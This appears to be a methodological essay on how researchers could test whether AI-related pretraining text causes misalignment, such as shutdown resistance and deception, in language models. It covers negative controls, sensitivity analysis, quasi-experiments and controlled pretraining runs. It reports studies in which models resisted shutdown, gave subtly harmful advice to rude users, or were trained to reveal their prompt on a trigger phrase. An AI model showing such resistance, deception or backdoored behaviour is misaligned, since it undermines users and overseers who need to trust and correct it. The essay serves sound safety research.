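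A researcher could compare behaviours such as resisting shutdown, deceiving developers and flattering users, counting how often AIs in the corpus show each one and how often the model does. A correlation between the two counts could have other causes. A test of deception may be easier to fail than a test of shutdown resistance. Human characters also lie much more often than they resist being switched off, so stories about people could produce the same ranking of behaviours.

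Comparing two models on the same set of behaviours removes some of these problems. Here is an invented example:

| | Resisting shutdown | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI stories with this behaviour, corpus A | 60% | 30% |
| Share of AI stories with this behaviour, corpus B | 40% | 30% |
| Misalignment rate, model A | 35% | 20% |
| Misalignment rate, model B | 25% | 15% |

Model A deceives 5 points more often than B and resists shutdown 10 points more often. The two corpora portray deception equally often, so something else probably explains the deception gap. If that other cause also adds 5 points to A's rate of resisting shutdown, the stories could account for only the other 5. This is a better estimate than the raw gap, but it would be wrong if, for example, B's developer had trained specifically against resisting shutdown. The method also requires corpora that portray AI differently.

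### Negative controls

Deception is a negative control in this example. A negative control is a variable that should show no effect, so any association with it points to bias. Epidemiologists use negative controls to detect confounding. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, describe two kinds. A negative-control outcome is something the supposed cause should not affect, and a negative-control exposure is something that should not affect the outcome being studied. Either must also share the confounders that could bias the main result.

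The tendency to pick the first option in a geography quiz is a reasonable negative-control outcome for AI-related text. Stories about robots should not affect this tendency, but model size and training on multiple-choice questions probably do. If models trained on more AI-related text appear better behaved and also show less of this tendency, familiarity with the test format may explain both. Mathematics scores would be a worse choice, because technical text about machine learning might improve them.

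Text about cryptocurrency could serve as a negative-control exposure. Like AI-related text, it became more common online during the 2010s and 2020s and appears in news and forums, so a corpus's date and filtering should affect how much it contains of both. There is little reason to think that cryptocurrency text makes a model resist shutdown.

Suppose that, across eight models, misalignment correlates at 0.75 with AI-related text and at 0.70 with cryptocurrency text, the control. These correlations are practically the same, and the 95% interval for the control runs from about −0.01 to 0.94. But the significance threshold for eight models is 0.71, so a researcher might wrongly report a correlation for AI-related text and none for the control. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result, which would prevent this mistake.

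Another method uses many negative controls to estimate how large an association bias alone can produce. The study that introduced it used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. It fitted a normal curve to the control estimates and compared the main result with that curve instead of with zero.

This method would suit open models because counting more topics requires no new training. A researcher could choose 60 topics unrelated to AI, measure their shares in each corpus and correlate each share with the misalignment rate. If 15 of them correlate at least as strongly as AI-related text does, the result for AI is unremarkable. The choice of topics matters because the method does not explicitly require the controls to share confounders with the main association. If most of the topics were like gardening, whose share of the web may have changed little over time, their correlations would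 not reflect the influence of date, and the result for AI would look more unusual than it is.

*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limitations, explains that measurement error or selection can make a control fail even without confounding. A control can also pass because two biases cancel out. For example, newer models might have less order bias because of practice but more because they are smaller, so release date would appear to have no effect on order bias.

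### Leaving out whole families

Holding out a whole family at a time would show whether a predictor had merely learned to recognise families. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses this test on methods that predict a model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. On most of its datasets, the predictions were worse for an unseen family than in ordinary cross-validation. Their accuracy also varied a lot between families. On one set of benchmarks, one method explained 87% of the variance for one held-out family and 32% for another.

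To apply the test to AI-related text, a researcher would fit the regression without one model family, predict that family's misalignment rate, and repeat this for every family. AI-related text passes if including it in the regression makes these predictions more accurate.

But text that has no effect can still pass this test. In the six invented models, misalignment rates depended only on size. If we treat each of the three sizes as a family, leave out each in turn, and predict its misalignment rate from the average of the other models, the mean error is 10 points. Predicting from AI-related text instead reduces the mean error to 6.3 points, a 37% improvement, which is larger than any in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. The text helps predict the left-out rates because it is related to size in the same way across all three families.

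### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts from the possibility that the researcher has missed a confounder, and calculates how strong it would need to be to explain away the result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a version for regression that builds on the omitted-variable formula. One of its main measures is the robustness value:

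RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f² = R² / (1 − R²)

R² here is the share of variation in behaviour that AI-related text accounts for, after any controls. The robustness value is how strongly a confounder would have to be related to both the text and the behaviour, equally for each, to reduce the estimate to zero.

The same six models can serve as an example. Suppose a researcher has not recorded their size. The correlation between AI-related text and misalignment is 0.853, so the calculation goes as follows:

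1. R² = 0.853² = 0.727
2. f² = 0.727 / 0.273 = 2.67
3. RV = ½ × (√(7.11 + 10.67) − 2.67) = 0.77

An equally balanced confounder would have to explain 77% of the variation in AI-related text and 77% of the variation in behaviour that the text leaves unexplained. These shares seem large, so the researcher might conclude that the result is safe.

However, a confounder can be more strongly related to behaviour than to text, or the reverse. If it explains all the remaining variation in behaviour, it needs to explain only 73% of the variation in text, which equals R², to produce the whole estimated effect. In the example, size determines every misalignment rate, and 73% of the variation in text lies between models of different sizes. The estimated effect is therefore entirely due to size, a confounder that the researcher might have dismissed as implausibly strong.

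In small samples, any statistically significant correlation also has a high robustness value. With ten models and no controls, the value is at least 55%, compared with a minimum of about 6% for a thousand models. A value of 60% from ten models therefore mostly reflects how strong a correlation must be to reach significance in such a small study.

To get some idea of whether a real confounder could be that strong, researchers can calculate how much of the variation in AI-related text they can predict from the date of each corpus. If date explains 80% of it, a robustness value of 60% is reassuring only if there is good reason to think that date has little to do with behaviour. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that sensitivity analysis usually requires this kind of judgement about how large a bias could plausibly be. It adds that most of the literature deals with unmeasured confounding,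 although other biases can be just as serious. The calculation above, for example, does not cover selective release.

A sensitivity analysis that uses several models from each family needs a correction. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) covers cases where everyone in a group receives the same treatment, as models do when they share a corpus. Only differences between groups can then bias the estimate, but the usual calculation also counts differences within groups and so understates robustness. In a study of how rising sea levels affect people's views on climate policy, the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. A simple solution for language models is to average the scores within each family before the analysis.

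### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher has many reasonable choices in this kind of study. Suppose there are two definitions of AI-related text, two ways to count it, two sets of models, two system prompts and two ways to adjust for size. That makes 32 analyses. If they were independent and nothing had any effect, there would be an 81% chance that at least one was significant at 5%. The real chance is lower because the analyses overlap, but still well above 5%. Researchers should therefore choose one main analysis before looking at the results, and report the other 31 alongside it.

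*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) is an unusually strict example. During development, the researchers fitted the method on two model families and tested it on a third, and the program stored its predictions before opening the results. For the later tests, they fixed the reporting rule and all 540 main predictions before running the training whose effects they were predicting.

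Studies of released models can't be quite so strict, because many of the scores are already public. But a researcher can publish predictions for a model that nobody has tested yet, such as Marin's 535-billion-parameter model. The researcher should publish two versions, one that uses the amount of AI-related text and one that uses only size, date and post-training. If both are equally accurate, AI-related text has added nothing to the prediction. If the first is more accurate, the association has passed a fair test, although an unrecorded difference between the models could still explain it.

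## Quasi-experiments and interventions inside one training run

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of AI-related text. One alternative is to study variation inside a single training run, where the architecture, settings and post-training are the same for every document. Some of these designs are quasi-experiments, which use variation that is close to random although nobody randomised it. Others change a small part of the data and repeat part of the training. Both cost far less than training a set of models from scratch.

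### Difference-in-differences

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a text has on a model's ability to predict it. Measuring this directly would require a second copy of the model, trained without the text. The paper instead uses difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, to estimate how well that copy would have predicted the text.

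The method scores the model on a batch of text at the last checkpoint before it trains on the batch, and again at a later checkpoint. It does the same for held-out text that the model never trains on, which shows how much the model would have improved anyway. Here are some invented scores (log-probabilities, where closer to zero is better):

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the batch | −5,000 | −4,940 | +60 |
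| Held-out text | −5,010 | −4,990 | +20 |

The estimated effect is 60 − 20 = 40. Comparing only the final scores would give 50, because the text in the batch was slightly easier to begin with.

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without training on the batch, the model's score on it would have changed by as much as its score on the held-out text. This is weaker than exchangeability, since one group can be easier than the other as long as both would have improved equally. The method also assumes that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. A near-copy of one of the batch's documents in an earlier batch would break this assumption, because the model would already have learned from the copy.

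Lesci and colleagues applied the method to eight sizes of Pythia, using 14,300 sequences from the training data and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. Every batch left some trace immediately after the model trained on it, but many batches had no significant trace left by the end of the first pass through the data. The last batches left the strongest traces. The researchers suspect this is because the learning rate is low by then, so later updates overwrite less.

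Anyone could repeat this analysis for AI-related documents, because Pythia's checkpoints and data order are public. The held-out sample would have to be much larger, because if 0.3% of text is AI-related, 2,000 held-out sequences contain about six examples. Documents from later batches could serve as extra controls until the model trains on them.

The result would show how long the model retains particular stories about AI. A story that is forgotten by this measure could still influence the model, because the method measures only how much better the model predicts that story than similar held-out text. For example, a model could retain none of a novel's sentences and still have learned from it that fictional computers tend to resist being switched off.

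### Regression discontinuity

Another quasi-experiment uses an arbitrary cutoff. Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which common methods build one entry at a time. Byte-pair encoding, for example, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new one. The order in which entries are added ranks them, and the developer keeps only the first 32,000, say.

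Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, wanted to know how much more probability a model gives to a string of characters when that string has its own token. Comparing all strings that have a token with all strings that don't would be misleading, because the first group is much more common in the training text. But the entry ranked 31,990 is very similar to the one ranked 32,010, and only the first gets a token. The researchers fitted

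Y = f(k) + ψW

where Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the string, k is its rank, and W is 1 if it made the vocabulary and 0 if it didn't. The function f describes how Y changes smoothly with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. The key assumption is continuity: without the cutoff, there would be no jump at that rank.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the jump was 2.88 on the log scale, so having its own token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 entries around the cutoff and stable with at least 1,000 on each side. A wider window provides more data but makes the estimate depend more on choosing the right f.

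The researchers had to train their own models because even open developers rarely publish the entries that just missed the vocabulary. Quality filters have a similar cutoff, and their records are better. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose scores round to at least 3, which means an unrounded score of about 2.5 or more, and the larger FineWeb corpus contains the pages it rejected. Pages that score 2.48 and 2.52 should be nearly alike, but FineWeb-Edu includes only the second. A researcher could select the AI-related pages near the threshold and test whether a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts the pages just above it better than those just below, or answers questions about them more accurately.

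This would take unrounded scores and many pages. If 0.3% of pages are AI-related, finding 1,000 AI-related pages on each side of the threshold means searching about 670,000 pages near it. A rejected page may also have reached the model through another source, such as DCLM. If the model trained on all the pages just above the threshold and 30% of those just below, the researcher should divide the jump by 0.7, the difference between the shares of pages it trained on. A jump of 14 would then imply an effect of 20.

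The design also measures only the effect of pages near the cutoff, which would mostly be moderately educational pages about AI. A story about a murderous robot probably scores well below 2.5, so the design can't measure the effect of the kind of text that worries people most.

### Checkpoints around batches rich in AI-related text

Perhaps a researcher could test the model's behaviour before and after a batch that happens to contain a lot of AI-related text, instead of studying individual documents. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so these batches occur at random. The developer and the date therefore couldn't explain why behaviour changed more after some batches than after others.

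But shuffling also makes the batches nearly identical. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and each step uses 1,024 sequences. If 0.3% of sequences are AI-related, an interval between checkpoints would contain about 3,072 of them, with a standard deviation of 55. The share of AI-related sequences would be between 0.289% and 0.311% in 95% of intervals.

Suppose, very generously, that each extra percentage point of AI-related text raises the misalignment rate by 10 points, and that a single interval produces the full effect. The misalignment rate would then differ by 0.2 points between an interval at the top of that range and one at the bottom. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points when the rate is 25%, so it could not detect the difference.

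The share of AI-related sequences varies more over shorter intervals. Over ten steps, the expected number is 31, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so the share would often be a fifth higher or lower than average. But ten steps of training hardly change a model, and developers don't save checkpoints every ten steps.

The amount of AI-related text changes more when a developer changes the data mixture, as at the start of midtraining. But those changes aren't random, and other kinds of text change at the same time, often along with the learning rate. Comparing checkpoints from before and after such a change therefore has the usual confounding, and the random variation elsewhere in the series is too small to matter.

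### One disposition per model

The designs above work for memorisation and vocabulary because each document or string has its own outcome, such as how well the model predicts a particular page. But a disposition such as willingness to deceive belongs to the whole model, so one training run produces one misalignment rate, however many documents it contains.

A difference-in-differences analysis cannot detect the text's effect if the outcome is the misalignment rate. That rate is measured for the whole model, so the documents in the batch and the held-out documents have the same score at every checkpoint. Subtracting one group's change from the other's always gives zero, however large the effect is.

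There is a related problem even when every document has its own outcome. Causal methods usually assume no interference, meaning that the treatment of one unit doesn't affect the outcome of another. With n documents, the outcome for document i must satisfy

Yᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ)

where a₁ to aₙ record which documents the model trained on. As König and colleagues point out, this is doubtful within a single run, because all the documents change the same parameters. They add that researchers have discussed this much less than exchangeability.

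The worry about AI-related text is that training on stories about fictional AIs changes how a model behaves in situations that no story described. This would be an effect on untreated units, so interference, which might be a small nuisance for some other questions, is the effect we want to measure here.

Suppose a batch contains stories about rogue AIs, and the model's score improves by 60 on those stories, by 35 on held-out stories about rogue AIs, and by 20 on other held-out text. The estimated effect is 25 with the held-out rogue-AI stories as the control and 40 with the other text. The difference of 15 may be what the model learned about rogue AIs in general, which the first comparison subtracts as if it were background improvement. Including the other text helps to recover it, provided that the model would otherwise have improved equally on both kinds of held-out text. Both estimates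 still measure how well the model predicts stories, not how it behaves.

### Invented AI systems with random traits

A researcher can get around the problem by creating many dispositions inside one model. The researcher invents 200 AI systems with different names and writes documents about each, tossing a coin to decide whether the documents show that system resisting shutdown or accepting it. After training, the researcher asks the model to act as each system in turn and counts how often it resists. Each system has its own outcome, and because the coin tosses assign systems at random, there is no other systematic difference between the two groups.

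Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used seven invented chatbots to test whether a model can recall a description from its training data and act on it. For example, one document might state that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the test prompt named Pangolin without mentioning German. To pass, the model had to answer in German.

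This failed at first. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description, and it performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Larger models did better, and even small ones could often recite a description they failed to act on. When the prompt identified a chatbot only by its fictional maker, so the model had to combine two facts, the highest accuracy was 9%.

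*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) applied the idea to newer models. It describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on questions and answers about similar chatbots, including one called Axolotl that uses only words beginning with vowels.

Adding 300 documents of about 1,000 tokens for each of 200 systems would take about 60 million tokens, a tiny addition to a pretraining run. If the misalignment rate varies between systems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between the two groups of 100 would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so one run could reliably detect a gap of about 6 points. The researcher should also ask the model to recall each description, because a model that never learned the descriptions would also show no gap.

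Interference doesn't disappear. These invented results show how it might look:

| Systems that the documents describe as | Resists shutdown before training | Resists shutdown after training |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | 20% | 45% |
| Accepting shutdown | 20% | 30% |

The 15-point gap is a sound estimate of how much the description matters for this mixture of documents. But resistance also rose by 10 points for the systems described as accepting shutdown. The model may have learned from the other 100 systems that AIs in general resist, or something else in its training may have caused the rise. A single run can't show which explanation is right.

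### From a named character to the model itself

A large gap in this experiment would show that descriptions of an AI influence how the model plays that AI. A competent model should follow such descriptions, just as it should write dialogue that suits a villain. The gap would not imply that the model behaves differently under its own name. Adding that name to the list would add only one system, with no comparison group.

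Berglund and colleagues did find that descriptions of one named AI could affect a model's behaviour more widely, but only after reinforcement learning. They took a smaller model already trained on the descriptions and trained it further with a prompt that mentioned Pangolin and asked for a film review. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time. A version that had not been trained on descriptions of Pangolin never learned to do this. The model trained on the descriptions also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots.

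*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides more direct evidence about a model's own conduct. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. Half featured a helpful character and half a dismissive one, and each type had its own odd habit. For example, when told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

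In ordinary conversations afterwards, the model used the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. It had learned both habits and used the one that matched the character it was playing.

Harmful habits can transfer too. In another experiment, 100 of the 6,000 training stories showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After fine-tuning on all 6,000, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When fine-tuned on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

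A researcher could apply this design to AI-related text by giving one habit to robots in the style of old films and another to fictional chatbots that resemble real products, then seeing which habit the model adopts. Each habit is a separate outcome, so a single run is enough to compare the two kinds of story. If the findings of *Story Imprinting* hold here, the chatbots would have more influence, and a large corpus about film robots might affect the model less than its size suggests.

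The result would still show only which kind of story influences the model more, not how many points either kind adds to its misalignment rate. A harmless habit such as talking about bees may also spread more easily than deception, which post-training discourages.

### Editing a batch and training again

A different approach accepts that each model has only one disposition and makes a second model cheaply. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a procedure with three steps:

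1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at some checkpoint.
2. Find documents related to those questions in the batch of data just before that checkpoint.
3. Edit or replace the documents, go back to the previous checkpoint, and repeat the training on the changed batch.

Everything else stays the same, including the learning rate and the order of the other documents. Interference between documents is no longer a problem because the comparison is between two complete models.

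The researchers repeated short stretches of OLMo 2's early training, 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. In their first case study, they looked at simple facts the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. For each fact, they removed documents that mentioned both key terms, such as "Paris" and "France", which made up 0.5–4.7% of the batch. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

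They then removed every document that mentioned either term, replacing 17–44% of the batch, and this completely prevented the model from learning the facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. Moving relevant documents into an earlier batch helped the model learn facts sooner, though not all of them.

Their second case study concerns something closer to a disposition. The models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for a profession. The researchers swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. This reduced the bias in both models, for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions.

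The third case study used harder multiple-choice questions. A search method called BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with a query, found the most relevant documents for each question, and the researchers replaced 1,000 per question:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy after repeating the original batch | Accuracy after replacing the matched documents | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
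| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

Accuracy fell everywhere but stayed far above the baseline, so the matched documents explain only part of the model's accuracy. Some of the rest probably came from earlier batches, and some from documents the search missed. Matching documents by meaning instead of wording had a smaller effect in every case. Finding the documents responsible for a general attitude to shutdown would presumably be harder than finding those that teach a fact.

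Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the model answered correctly at the checkpoint, so its accuracy there was 100% by construction. When they repeated the same training on the same data, accuracy was only 78–90%, as the column for the original batch shows. They attribute the variation between identical runs to the way training is distributed across GPUs. Anyone who compared an edited run with the original checkpoint, instead of with repeated runs, would mistake some of this noise for an effect of the edit. They therefore ran every condition three or five times.

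A researcher could keep each story about AI but change what the AI does in it. For example, a computer that locks out its crew could open the door instead. This holds the amount of AI-related text fixed and changes only how it depicts AI. The edited stories also replace the originals, so the researcher doesn't need to choose other text to fill the gap.

It is hard to choose when to intervene, however. An early checkpoint learns quickly but may not be capable enough to follow a scenario about shutdown, so its answers would be guesses. A late checkpoint can follow the scenario but has already been trained on most of its text. For OLMo 2 1B, 500 steps cover about a billion tokens. If 0.3% of them are AI-related, the researcher can edit about 3 million tokens. The smallest addition of misaligned-AI documents in *Alignment Pretraining* was about 160 times as large. A null result from such a small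 edit would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of AI-related text over a whole run. Repeating a longer stretch of training would help, but the compute required rises in proportion to its length.

### Ten experiments in one run

If a full training run is necessary, several research teams can share it. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a version of OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at once. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data.

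The experiments covered very different subjects. One inserted answers to benchmark questions to measure how much they inflated the model's scores. Answers repeated 4 times raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and answers repeated 144 times raised it by 19. Another trained the model to reveal its prompt in response to a trigger phrase. In a third, synthetic mathematics problems made up only 0.09% of the data but clearly improved the model's reasoning on such problems. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five reproduced those studies' main findings.

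The model otherwise remained much like the original, OLMo 2 1B. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, it scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original at the same stage.

The main risk is that one experiment affects another's outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this with a test that needs little compute. They briefly trained an intermediate checkpoint on text that included about 1% data from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and put the results in a table, with the experiments' data in the rows and their outcomes in the columns. If the experiments are independent, only the diagonal should show large changes.

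They first checked the test on benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to the easier ARC questions raised accuracy on the harder ones by 6.2 points, so the test can detect an interaction. The test found no significant interactions among the ten experiments, although it was unsuitable for one of them, a study of verbatim memorisation.

A run like this could include an experiment on AI-related text and change enough tokens for it. *Alignment Pretraining* used about 5.5 billion tokens when it spread documents throughout training, not much more than the ten experiments here combined. But the run would still produce only one misalignment rate. If that rate differed from the original model's, any of the other nine experiments could also explain the difference. The one that teaches the model to reveal its prompt is an obvious candidate, since it rewards a kind of misbehaviour.

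The interaction test could help rule this out. A researcher would briefly train a checkpoint on each of the other experiments' data and check whether the misalignment rate changes. A brief test might miss an interaction that builds up slowly, and a test with 1,000 questions would miss a change of one or two percentage points. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour, so stories about loyal AIs and stories about treacherous ones should not be separate experiments in the same run if both use the misalignment rate as their outcome.

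Invented AI systems fit this approach better, because each has its own outcome. One of the ten experiments inserted texts about fictional entities and tested every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned about them. If the model was behind schedule, a program added more of the texts. A study with random traits could use the same method to make sure that the model learns about the invented systems, as long as it changed the number of documents equally for every system. Otherwise, systems with traits that are harder to learn would get more documents, and the two groups would differ in the number of documents as well as in the trait assigned by coin toss.

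### Why fine-tuning is a different treatment

Most of the evidence about invented chatbots and imitated characters comes from fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat many times. König and colleagues call this a proxy treatment. It can stand in for pretraining on the same text only if

τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ)

where a is adding the text to pretraining and a′ is fine-tuning on it. They give an example from privacy research in which this fails. Studies often fine-tune a model on private documents several times over, then measure how much it reveals. In pretraining, a model typically sees a document once and forgets much of it, so the fine-tuning studies overestimate the leak.

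AI-related text has the same problem in a more extreme form. The 100 harmful stories in *Story Imprinting* were 1.7% of the fine-tuning data. At about 1,000 tokens each, they would be 0.00005% of a pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, roughly 35,000 times less concentrated. They also came at the end of training, so no later text could overwrite them. Lesci and colleagues found that models memorise the most recent text most strongly, and the watermarks that Bordt and Pawelczyk hid in their training data were easier to detect in text from late in the run. The much larger effect of late documents in *Alignment Pretraining* fits this pattern.

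Another difference is that fine-tuning a finished assistant changes a character that already exists, while pretraining text helps form the characters from which post-training builds the assistant. Most of the models in *Story Imprinting* also learned the stories as their own replies to user requests, which may connect the text more closely to the assistant than training on a web page would. But *Story Imprinting* found broadly similar results when a base model was trained on the stories as plain documents, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

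Fine-tuning can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories in which people from elite universities argued for protecting future generations and people from other universities argued for helping those alive today. The model then chose a charity focused on the future 71.8% of the time, up from 16.3% before fine-tuning. A second model, fine-tuned on stories that assigned the universities at random, still did so 69.2% of the time. Only the comparison between the two fine-tuned models showed that nearly all of the increase came from fine-tuning on such stories at all, rather than from the pairing of universities with views.

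Pretraining may have a larger effect than fine-tuning experiments show, so their results can't be treated as an upper limit. Berglund and colleagues note that a large and varied training set could make it harder for a model to retrieve a particular description, but could also give it a richer picture of the world that makes the description easier to use. Pretraining includes thousands of different portrayals of AI, and fine-tuning on a few thousand similar stories might not reproduce their combined effect.

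Fine-tuning is more useful for comparing kinds of text. If stories about chatbots change a model's behaviour more than stories about robots do, with equal amounts of text and the same settings, that ranking may well hold in pretraining, even though the sizes of the effects won't. Researchers could use such rankings to decide which kinds of text are worth testing in a full pretraining run.

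## Controlled pretraining runs and the study that would settle the question

The direct way to test the effect of AI-related text is to train the same model several times and change only that text. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Its results are the best evidence so far that such text affects behaviour, but some of its comparisons are much more convincing than others.

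### The models and their scores

The researchers used 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text for pretraining and another 50 billion tokens for midtraining. They compared four arms, each using a different version of this data. The baseline arm used the data unchanged. The filtered arm left out documents that matched the keyword list. The hostile arm added roughly 5.5 billion tokens of text about AIs that misbehave, and the friendly arm added the same amount of text about AIs that behave well.

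Other language models wrote the added documents. For each of the 2,671 questions based on AI safety articles, these models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents included news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The 1,503 textbook questions, which had no matching documents, tested whether the effects spread to new scenarios.

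Other models received only about 0.5 billion tokens of these documents, late in training. The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training. These are the misalignment rates in the February 2026 version of the study (an earlier draft built the friendly arm on filtered data, so its figures are not comparable):

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
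|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Hostile text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Hostile text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Hostile text at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Friendly text throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Friendly text in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Friendly text at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Among the base models, friendly text had a much larger effect than filtering. Doing both, with friendly text throughout, brought the rate to 4% on each set of questions.

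Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on about 270,000 pairs of answers, with no reinforcement learning. The last column shows the results when the system prompt contained only answering instructions. The model with hostile text throughout did better than the baseline with this prompt, with each of the three other system prompts, and on the textbook questions. The models that received hostile text late did worse than the baseline in all of these tests. Hostile text therefore seems to have had opposite effects on the finished assistant, depending on when the model trained on it.

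The researchers suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. That is possible, but this model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though hostile documents were as common in that data as before. The researchers call the drop unexpected and found no obvious mistake in their setup. The drop could be a quirk of one training run.

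The friendly models got worse during post-training. The researchers attribute this to the safety examples, which mostly dealt with misuse, such as dangerous requests from users, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

### What each comparison isolates

The filtered model differs from the baseline in more than its AI-related text. The flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data included material on software, biology and military topics, and the researchers replaced it by repeating documents they had kept. The filtered model trained on 453.5 billion distinct tokens, some of them more than once. Either the repetition or the loss of text on other subjects could have changed its answers.

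The filtered model did about as well as the baseline on ability tests (an average of 48%, against 49%), which makes a general loss of ability an unlikely explanation. But the similar scores don't show that AI-related text was the part of the removed 9.30% that mattered. A further arm that dropped a random 9.30% and filled the gap with repeated text would at least measure the effect of repetition.

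The baseline's order bias is also too small to explain the whole gap. For order bias alone to raise a score from 31% to 45%, a model would have to choose by position in about three quarters of questions, and would pick the first option about 87% of the time. For most prompts, the base models favoured the first option 40–60% of the time.

The comparison between hostile and friendly text is better controlled. The same models wrote both sets of documents, which covered the same situations and had about the same total length. The 42-point gap between 51% and 9% is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much the AIs' conduct in the documents matters.

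The difference between either arm and the baseline is harder to interpret, because both arms added a large amount of machine-written text about AI safety dilemmas. The midpoint of 51% and 9% is 30%, which is 15 points below the baseline. If good and bad conduct had equal and opposite effects, which nobody has tested, the documents would have lowered misalignment by 15 points regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The AIs' conduct would have raised or lowered misalignment by another 21 points.

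Those 15 points could be chance variation between pretraining runs. The baseline was a checkpoint from an earlier project, while the filtered arm and the two arms with added text throughout had new pretraining runs. On the article questions, the filtered model scored 31% and the two models with added text averaged 30%. On the textbook questions, the figures were 22% and 23%. If the older run happened to score about 15 points too high, filtering had no effect and friendly text had a smaller effect than it seems. This is speculative, but a study with one pretraining run per arm can't rule it out.

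The models that received documents late in training avoid this problem because they started from the baseline's pretrained checkpoint. Hostile text in midtraining raised the rate from 45% to 67%, and friendly text lowered it to 6%. These are the study's most convincing results, but they concern text concentrated late in training rather than scattered through a web corpus.

All of these results also depend on tests that closely resemble the added documents. The training used thousands of documents per article question, which comes close to teaching the answers. The researchers reply that friendly text had nearly the same effect on the textbook questions, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format and on similar subjects.

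Another of their experiments suggests that it matters how closely the training text resembles the test questions. They tried midtraining on fiction with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and this worked much less well than midtraining on documents based on the test scenarios. They offer two possible reasons: the scenario documents were closer to the questions, and more of their text was about what the AI does.

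The researchers say they used two-option questions so that they could compare more training conditions, since testing complicated behaviour would have required fewer, more capable models. They also checked that the questions were valid. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice also scored worse. These checks show that the labels make sense, but also that a competent reader can easily tell which answer the developers want. A model could therefore learn to pick that answer without becoming less likely to misbehave in a real task.

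### One run per arm

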